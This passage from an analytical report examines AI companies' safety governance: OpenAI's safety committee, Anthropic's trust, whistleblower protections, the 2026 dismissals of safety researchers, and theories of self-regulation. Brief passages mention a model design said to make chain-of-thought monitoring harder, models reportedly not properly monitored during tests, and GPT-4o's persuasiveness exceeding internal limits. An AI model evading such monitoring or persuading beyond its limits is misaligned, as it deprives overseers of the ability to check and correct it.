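The committee also has a lot to cover. Kolter told the Associated Press that its work ranges from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that it was the company that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's committee has the power to stop the company's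 releases.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors, who supervise the managers who decide on releases, but it does not review models itself. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a single special share that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The trust therefore has more power than OpenAI's committee over who runs the company, but less over any particular model.

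The trust does well on appointments and interests because its trustees elect their own successors and none has a financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

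The trust's majority on the board has been less secure than the filing suggests. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up a majority. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The trust had not replaced him by late October, so its own delay left it without a majority for those months. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive could break a tie under the corporate charter in force just before the share sale.

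The new structure also lets insiders contest one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board, and without that seat the trust would lack a majority. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for the seat, or its decision to remove the occupant without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee (Reuters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

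Through another special share, the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on the remaining three directors and most other matters, so public investors have little influence over either group of directors. Anthropic completed the sale in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from it and a simultaneous private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, which is more like OpenAI's. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both. Unlike OpenAI's committee, neither this committee nor the trust operates under an agreement with a state attorney general. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October.

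The agreement matters because it probably contains the rules for ending the trust. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) explains that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School regard investors' power to end the trust as a strength. Fried expects trustees who can lose their positions to push for safety without going too far, but he thinks OpenAI's nonprofit directors are no more constrained than they were when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

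Fried and Reiter base their warning on Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. The next year, Unilever overrode them and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors most worried about safety tried to remove Altman and lost their own seats.

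This is a good argument against giving a few people unlimited power over a company, but a weaker one against a safety committee. Halting one release until the company fixes a problem is a much narrower act than dismissing its chief executive, and Kolter's committee has reportedly obtained delays without a revolt. Fried also underrates the risk that the power to end the trust could make trustees back down in the kind of dispute Anthropic created them for.

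### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had an earlier joint safety board, the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of it.

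Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, testified about the episode at Musk's trial. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was right to separate the precedent from the model's risk. A harmless result does not excuse a skipped review, because the companies could not know beforehand how the test would turn out.

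On paper, the joint board failed most of the five tests. It belonged to the two companies that stood to profit from a release and answered to nobody outside them. It had the right to approve models, but it could use that right only if someone submitted them.

OpenAI's directors were no better informed. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the outside directors learned of the Indian test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long meeting. Altman had not mentioned the test in that meeting. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, also testified that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's position on the launch of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo (Sarkari Forms). According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the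 model turned out to be harmless. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove, and the jury later ruled against Musk.

### What company law and audit practice suggest

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, gives boards a reason to create safety committees because it requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of their business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for managers to report to it on the subject. Two years later, a Delaware judge let a similar case proceed against directors of Boeing, whose board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety when two 737 MAX planes crashed. Directors find it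 harder to claim they were unaware of a risk if a committee has a defined job and receives scheduled reports.

Audit committees are the best-developed model for an independent board committee. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, can hire its own advisers at the company's expense, and must give employees a confidential way to raise accounting concerns. April Klein, an accounting researcher, found in 2002 that companies with more independent audit committees showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, though the study could not prove that the committees were the cause.

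Enron also shows that formal independence can achieve little. Its audit committee consisted of outside directors, and the chair was an accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school. The committee still approved or missed the arrangements that brought the company down. Some members had financial ties to Enron, and the committee relied on executives and on an auditor that earned large consulting fees from the company.

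Critics of safety committees argue that directors will protect the company's interests when these conflict with the public's, because they owe their duties to the company. Critics also object that directors see mainly what managers choose to show them, as OpenAI's board found with the test in India.

OpenAI's agreement with California partly answers the first objection, since it requires directors to put the mission before profit in safety decisions. Anthropic's directors may still weigh safety against stockholders' interests. But a legal duty does not remove a director's personal or commercial interests. It also has little effect unless someone can enforce it, and at OpenAI enforcement depends mainly on two attorneys general with many other responsibilities.

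The second objection is harder to meet by choosing better directors. Audit practice addresses it by having an outside firm inspect the records and report directly to the directors, which gives the committee its own source of facts. For AI, an equivalent team could run its own tests on unreleased models, read the logs of internal tests and speak to safety staff without their managers present. The committee would then rely on external review rather than replace it.

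OpenAI's nonprofit could ask for much of this now. California's memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. As of September 2026, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board.

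## Employees who report safety concerns to outsiders

OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model only if someone tells it about a problem. Public officials depended on staff even more in 2024, because no American agency had inspectors inside an AI company. A skipped test is also hard to detect from outside, since users see the same finished model whether or not the test was run. The public learned of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India because Daniel Kokotajlo told a newspaper.

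An employee with a safety concern can raise it in three ways. They can use an *internal channel* (a manager, hotline or board committee). They can make a *protected report* to a public authority under a law that forbids the employer from punishing them for it. Or they can make a *public disclosure* to the press or anyone else outside the company who is not a public authority, including a safety researcher at another organisation.

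| Route | What OpenAI's contracts allowed in early 2024 | What the law protected |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Yes, with an anonymous hotline from March | Reports of suspected violations of law |
| Protected report | Disputed: staff alleged that they needed the company's consent | Reports of suspected violations of law |
| Public disclosure | No internal information and, for many who had left, no criticism at all | Very little |

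California law mattered most because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. It protects employees who report something they reasonably believe is illegal to a superior or a public agency. Federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation. Neither law covers a conversation with a journalist. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so an employee outside these protections has little recourse.

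### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024, within days of the Superalignment leaders' resignations, Vox reported on the agreements that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company. Staff could lose vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign or later broke the agreement. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. In doing so he risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

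Unlike an ordinary secrecy agreement, OpenAI's covered opinions as well as information. A former employee who thought the company was careless, based only on public evidence, could not say so. A company has an obvious interest in protecting its designs, but much less interest in stopping people from stating conclusions they drew from public information.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may not have read them closely, but that would mean the chief executive did not know how his company was keeping former staff quiet.

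OpenAI says it told current and former employees in May that it had voided the bans on criticism, then sent a second message and updated the documents in July. The duty of confidentiality remained, so former employees could now criticise OpenAI but could not necessarily describe the tests that had prompted their criticism.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", words quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and asked the companies to accept four principles:

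1. Do not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, and do not withhold vested pay from critics.
2. Create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

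OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand. The fourth was the hardest for any company to accept, because it would let individual employees publish company secrets if they decided the other channels had failed. It would matter less at a company that met the second demand, since employees with a trusted route to a regulator would seldom need to go to the press.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The letter did lack detail, which made the charge hard to assess. But the signatories were still bound by confidentiality, and their complaint was that they could not give the details safely.

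### The testing of GPT-4o

On 12 July, employees told The Washington Post that OpenAI had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and then pressed its safety team to finish testing for catastrophic risks in about a week. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Grassley (2024), the Republican senator, later noted that several employees had said the company "squeezed" and "skirted" its own procedures.

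OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the team had run enough tests, but that doing so in a single week was not the best approach.

The two sides agreed on much of what had happened but disagreed about how bad it was. A team can run a standard set of questions through a model in a few days, but it takes longer to find abilities that appear only with the right prompting, or to repeat a test with an odd result. In August, OpenAI published a "medium" rating for GPT-4o's persuasiveness, low enough for release under its rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in September, however, that an analysis done after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. More time for testing might not have changed the decision to release the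 model, but OpenAI would have made it with better information.

Outsiders could not have learned about the schedule from the model or from OpenAI's launch announcement. The Post reported it, but only two months after the release. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2024), Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI's employees seemed to have aired their concerns publicly only after products were released. Such disclosures can embarrass a company into testing its next model more carefully, but they come too late to delay the one already released.

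### The securities complaint and two letters from Congress

On 1 July a group of OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed. An SEC rule forbids anyone from stopping or hindering people who want to contact the commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing secrecy agreements. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

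The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had broken federal law in four ways. The agreements

- banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- kept the agreements themselves secret, although they contained violations;
- made staff give up the rewards that Congress had created for people who report violations.

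The fourth point involved large sums, since the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The whistleblowers wanted the commission to act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts. They argued that without enforcement, AI companies would keep signalling to employees that they had to maintain a "code of silence".

The complaint was about contracts, though many of the underlying worries were about AI models. The whistleblowers probably went to the SEC because it had an enforceable rule on secrecy agreements, while no agency had one on testing models for biological weapons risks. A successful complaint would have made it safer to report securities fraud, but would have done less to protect someone who wanted to report a dangerous model.

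Grassley had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for over a decade. His staff asked OpenAI for records on 19 and 29 July, and on 1 August he sent Altman three questions with a deadline of 15 August. He asked for the new agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023.

He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Even one request would suggest that an employee thought the law required the company's consent, which it does not. An answer of zero would be harder to interpret, because employees who feared the company might not ask for permission.

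Warren and Trahan followed on 8 August and asked for answers by 22 August. They wanted to know how many reports OpenAI's Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined any of the people involved. They also asked which document would prevail if the employee handbook conflicted with an employee's contract. This mattered because a permissive handbook gives little assurance to an employee whose signed contract contradicts it.

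Warren and Trahan argued that Altman's investments made protection for whistleblowers more important. He controlled 7.6 percent of Reddit, and the value of his stake rose by $69 million when Reddit announced a deal with OpenAI. They feared that such investments gave him more reason to release products quickly, though the Reddit deal is better evidence of a conflict of interest in contracts than of a motive to rush safety tests.

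Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the effect of the agreements on staff, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. His objection was reasonable, because asking Altman questions did not change the legal position of an employee deciding whether to speak.

### Dangers that break no law

If an employee testing GPT-4o had told a public authority in May 2024 that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests, the employee would probably have had no protection from dismissal, because no law required those tests and so there was no violation to report. A lawyer might have argued that rushing the tests deceived investors or customers, but that theory was untested, and the employee would have risked their job by relying on it.

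Some whistleblower laws cover danger as well as illegality. A federal statute protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that most state laws protect only reports of violations and that New York's is an exception. They write as advocates for whistleblowers, but this gap is clear from the laws themselves.

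California's SB 53 has partly closed the gap in legal protection for these employees since January 2026. The law forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or to make contracts that prevent such reports. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for "catastrophic" (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). An employee may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without being able to say that it could cause that much harm.

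However, they omit that the law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must now follow their own safety frameworks, so skipping a test that the framework requires is a violation an employee can report. A test squeezed into a week is a harder case. If the framework doesn't specify how long testing should take, the company may have complied, and the employee would instead have to show a reasonable belief in a catastrophic danger.

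SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Motives are often hard to establish. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

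The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. It protects reports only to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator is not protected. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give people who use it monthly updates.

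Congress has considered broader protection. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if there has been no catastrophe and no law has been broken. It would also cover contractors, who do some of the testing at AI companies. Neither proposal had become law by late August 2026.

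Since August 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect people who go public, for instance when there is an imminent danger to the public, but only if they are disclosing a breach.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that examined the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang managed safety programmes. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), they had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outsiders.

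OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR.

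The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company had objected, verbally but not in writing, to the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI reportedly told Balesni that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They deny that they went beyond their jobs in talking to outsiders. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They add that Wang had received the email access for recruiting, asked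 the IT department to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported the mistake within minutes.

The researchers also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The article suggested that the design made it harder to monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that staff read for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs.

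Later reports clarified what OpenAI suspected. The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

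Disappearing messages are weak evidence for or against a leak, since many people use them for privacy. But they make a leak harder to rule out and can cause trouble for a company under investigation. State attorneys general had told OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the break-in, although OpenAI did not give this as its reason in its early public statements.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for whistleblowers, stresses that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor. The timing looks bad but also fits OpenAI's account, because an inquiry that began after the leak of 1 September could easily have ended a month later.

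The researchers' most serious warning is that colleagues will now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside evaluators. This is a prediction, and nobody has published evidence on how OpenAI's staff have behaved since. But it is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because employees who do not know which act led to the dismissals may avoid anything similar.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

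Citing The New York Times, the members wrote in their letter that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to Congress in August, so the members learned of them from the press.

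### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

OpenAI has good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders. A rival or a foreign government could profit from its model designs, and details of a weakness could help an attacker. Police had already arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The five senators had also pressed the company in 2024 to protect its models from theft, and William Saunders had criticised its security in front of Congress. A company cannot meet those demands if each employee decides privately which outsiders may learn its secrets.

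Employees can give some warnings without revealing confidential information. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control, and the speaker of New York's city council invited the former researcher to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But an evaluator investigating a particular failure needs someone to explain which logs exist, what a strange entry means and whether monitoring was switched on. If staff answer only the questions they are asked, an evaluator who does not know what to ask for may never find the important records.

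These interests conflict less than the dispute suggests. OpenAI could name outside evaluators staff may speak to freely, require those evaluators to keep its designs confidential, and have everyone use a recorded channel. It could still forbid private conversations about model architecture with anyone else. The researchers asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

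Much therefore depends on whether such rules existed before the dismissals. If OpenAI had told Korbak in writing what he could share with METR and he ignored it, the company had a strong case against him. If OpenAI was still writing the rules, as the researchers say, it should have corrected him before dismissing him. The company could publish the policies without revealing anything about its models. The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could also examine the chats privately and say publicly whether anyone had broken a clear rule.

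## Whether outside pressure caused the reorganisations, and what they did to oversight

OpenAI changed its safety bodies at least six times between May and October 2024, while legislators, reporters and its own staff were pressing it about safety. That pressure may have caused the changes, but safety leaders were also resigning in those months, the company was raising billions of dollars, and its models were becoming more capable. Any of these could also explain some of the changes.

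| Date (2024) | OpenAI | Public bodies | Staff, press and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 May | Releases GPT-4o; dissolves Superalignment | | Sutskever and Leike resign; Vox reports on the exit agreements |
| 21 May | | California's Senate passes SB 1047 | |
| 23 May | Releases former staff from bans on criticism | | |
| 28 May | Forms the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | | |
| 4 June | | | "Right to Warn" letter |
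| 1 July | | | Whistleblowers write to the SEC |
| 12–13 July | | | Washington Post reports on rushed tests and secrecy agreements |
| 19 July | | Senator Grassley's staff ask for records | |
| 22 July | Moves the head of Preparedness (reported that week) | Five senators write to Altman | |
| 29 July | | Grassley's staff ask again | |
| 31 July | Replies to the five senators | | |
| 1 August | | Grassley writes to Altman | |
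| 5 August | | | Elon Musk sues OpenAI |
| 8 August | Zico Kolter joins the board | Warren and Trahan write to Altman | |
| 21 August | Opposes SB 1047 | | |
| 29 August | Agrees to testing by the US AI Safety Institute | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | |
| 12 September | Releases its first o1 models | Senate hearing announced | |
| 16 September | Makes the SSC independent of management | | |
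| 17 September | | Senate hearing | |
| 25 September | Creates Mission Alignment | | Reuters reports a plan to end the nonprofit's control |
| 29 September | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 2 October | Raises $6.6 billion | | |
| 23 October | Dissolves AGI Readiness | | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns |

### Did regulators cause the changes?

OpenAI created the SSC 55 days before the five senators' letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The company could have been responding to pressure it expected, as SB 1047 had passed one chamber of California's legislature a week before the committee was formed. But no public document shows that the directors were considering the bill, and OpenAI had a more urgent problem with its own staff that month.

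The case that regulators prompted the changes is stronger for September. In July the five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI planned to involve independent experts in its governance, "such as in its safety and security committee". Eight weeks later, OpenAI removed Altman and the employees from the committee and announced a university professor as its chair. The announcement came a day before the Senate hearing, which the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2024) had publicised on 12 September. The board had approved the committee's new terms on a Sunday, which suggests some hurry.

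But OpenAI had also set itself a deadline. When it formed the committee in May, it allowed 90 days for a review of its safeguards, after which the full board would consider the results and the company would publish an update. The 90 days ended on 26 August, so an announcement in mid-September was about due with or without a hearing. The senators may have influenced the committee's recommendations, and the hearing may have influenced when OpenAI published them, but the dates don't prove either.

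Coincidences were also likely that summer. The table lists nine dates between July and September on which a public body acted. Together with the days immediately before and after, they cover 27 of the quarter's 92 days, so an announcement made on a random day would have had a 29 percent chance of falling on or next to one of them. Kolter joined OpenAI's board on the day Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, but recruiting a director takes longer than a day, so their letter is unlikely to have prompted his appointment.

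Similarly, the senators' letter may have brought forward the announcement of OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, but it probably did not start the negotiations. The senators asked on 22 July whether OpenAI would give the government its next model to test, and Altman announced nine days later that an agreement was on the way. However, according to Bloomberg, he wrote that his team "has been working" with the institute, so the talks had already begun.

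### Staff, money and larger models

Staff departures and bad press are the best explanation for what OpenAI did in May. The clearest example is the exit agreements, which Vox revealed on 17 May. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements' bans on criticism six days later, two months before the senators asked about them. The company then formed the SSC on 28 May. Morris's report that day was only partly right to call the committee a replacement for the safety team that Altman had dismantled, to the anger of employees, because Superalignment did research and the committee reviewed procedures. But OpenAI had just lost its two best-known safety researchers, and it had an obvious reason to show that someone senior was still in charge of safety.

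The same disclosures by staff can make regulators look more influential than they were. The first footnote in the senators' letter cites five press reports, based largely on what current and former employees had told reporters. Grassley (2024) likewise relied on the whistleblowers' complaint and two Washington Post articles. These reports embarrassed OpenAI and prompted the letters, so when OpenAI later changed something, it may have been responding to the reports and might have done the same without the letters. Staff also kept up the pressure after May. By September, more than 30 current and former employees had publicly supported SB 1047 against the company's position, according to TIME.

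Fundraising could also explain the September change. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI's next funding round, at a valuation of up to $150 billion, might depend on changing its corporate structure. To make that change, the company needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general who supervise its nonprofit, and a visibly independent safety committee might have helped persuade them. But no public evidence shows that OpenAI had this in mind, and investors who wanted quick growth had little reason to ask for a committee that could delay products.

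At the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against him, Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had an interest in making this argument because the lawsuit was about that structure. The argument also explains why OpenAI has investors better than it explains why the company reorganised its safety teams.

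Commercial pressure is a better explanation for the slow weakening of those teams. William Saunders told the Senate hearing that OpenAI often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Rosie Campbell, who left after the AGI Readiness team closed, testified at Musk's trial that OpenAI had become "more like a product-focused organization" (quoted in NeuronFeed, *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*). Both describe a gradual shift, which would not show up in a timeline of announcements even if it was the most important cause.

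OpenAI attributed the changes to its models becoming more capable. In May it linked the new committee to the start of training on its next frontier model, and in September it wrote that the company had grown and its work "has become more complex". This is plausible. The o1 models, released four days before the September announcement, were its first rated "medium" for chemical and biological weapons, and the committee had reviewed their test results. But OpenAI is almost always preparing a more capable model, so the same explanation could be given for a reorganisation at almost any time. It also does not explain why the company closed the team that studied the most capable future models, or why harder technical problems required the chief executive to leave the committee.

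Public pressure plausibly led OpenAI to set up a committee, make it independent and sign a testing agreement, but it is a poor explanation for why the company closed a safety team, which no legislator had asked it to do. Other companies also reorganised without receiving a letter from the five senators. Google moved its safety teams between January and April 2024, before most of the events in the table, and Anthropic appointed a new person to its top safety post in October.

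Stronger evidence would include dated drafts of the committee's recommendations, or board minutes that record why the directors accepted them. Something close to this exists for 2025, when OpenAI signed an agreement with California that listed each of the state's conditions. The events of 16 November 2026 are as ambiguous as those of September 2024. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company, and California sued it the same day. A programme with four partners takes longer than a day to arrange, so the lawsuit cannot have caused it, but the state's investigation, announced in September, might have sped it up.

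### Pre-emptive self-regulation

A company can adopt a safety measure to make a law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how this can succeed. To get a new law, people have to learn about a problem, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect the law to be worth the effort. A company can therefore prevent a campaign by voluntarily giving the public part of what it wants.

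Suppose a strict law would be worth 8 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 5, leaving a net gain of 3. If the company voluntarily does something worth 4, the law would add only another 4, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public gives up the campaign. It loses the law but ends up with 4 instead of 3 because it avoids the cost of campaigning. For this reason, Maxwell and colleagues conclude that self-regulation can benefit everyone once one counts the costs of influencing policy.

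They also tested part of the theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. The cuts were real, which matters because people often assume that a measure adopted to avoid a law must be a sham.

A real voluntary measure can still reduce expected spending on safety if it makes a law less likely to pass. If a proposed law would cost an AI company 10 and has a 60 percent chance of passing, the company's expected cost is 6. Suppose the company could adopt a voluntary measure that costs 3 and counts towards compliance, so that the law would cost only another 7 if it passed. If the measure reduces the law's chances to 20 percent, the expected cost becomes 3 + (0.2 × 7) = 4.4. The company's expected cost and the expected spending on safety both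 fall by 1.6.

There are three possible outcomes behind that average:

- In 20 percent of cases the law passes either way, and the company spends 10.
- In 40 percent the measure stops a law that would have passed, and the company spends 3 instead of 10.
- In the other 40 percent there would have been no law, and the company spends 3 instead of nothing.

The public loses in the second case and gains in the third. An observer who saw only that the company had spent 3 and no law had passed could not tell which case had occurred. With these numbers, the measure saves the company money only if it cuts the law's chances below about 43 percent. Spending is also an imperfect proxy for safety, because some of the 10 might have gone to paperwork.

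OpenAI's behaviour in 2024 fits parts of this account. It faced a serious bill, SB 1047, opposed it and strengthened its own safety committee. But there is no evidence that the committee made the bill less likely to become law. In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's design, and the legislature had already passed the bill by the time OpenAI made the committee independent. OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team 24 days after the veto. It may have done so because it no longer feared a law, but the simpler explanation is that the team's leader had just resigned.

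Governments may also use voluntary agreements as weak tools because political opposition has blocked anything stronger, as *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models. The White House commitments of 2023 arguably fit this explanation better, since Congress was not close to passing a law that they could have prevented. If the law in the example had started with a 5 percent chance of passing, its expected cost would have been only 0.5. A company would then have spent 3 only for some other reason, such as good publicity or a real concern about safety.

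### Symbolic compliance

Pre-emptive self-regulation does at least some of what the public wanted. A company can also create a structure that mainly shows outsiders it is taking a problem seriously. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal offices and procedures because society expects respectable organisations to have them. When these interfere with daily work, organisations tend to keep them on paper while people carry on as before.

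Lauren Edelman, another sociologist, applied this to American civil rights law in 1992. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains that the law banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many created offices and grievance procedures. In a later research summary, Edelman described such structures as "symbols of attention to law". Some became standard because they were good at showing effort, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

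The next step, which *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) calls "legal deference to symbolic compliance", is the most worrying for AI. Courts accept an employer's procedures as evidence that it obeyed the law, without looking hard at whether they work. The White House commitments, such as the promise to "empower" safety teams, were at least as vague as civil rights law, and no court could enforce them.

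Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on AI ethics at Google, similarly told the Senate that companies find safety teams useful "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but usually leave those teams out of important decisions. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, repeated an industry joke in which regulators are a bear chasing technology companies, and each company only needs to outrun the slowest of the others. If companies think this way, they will copy each other's committees and do slightly more than the worst company does. Both witnesses had seen how large companies treat safety staff, though neither was describing the SSC.

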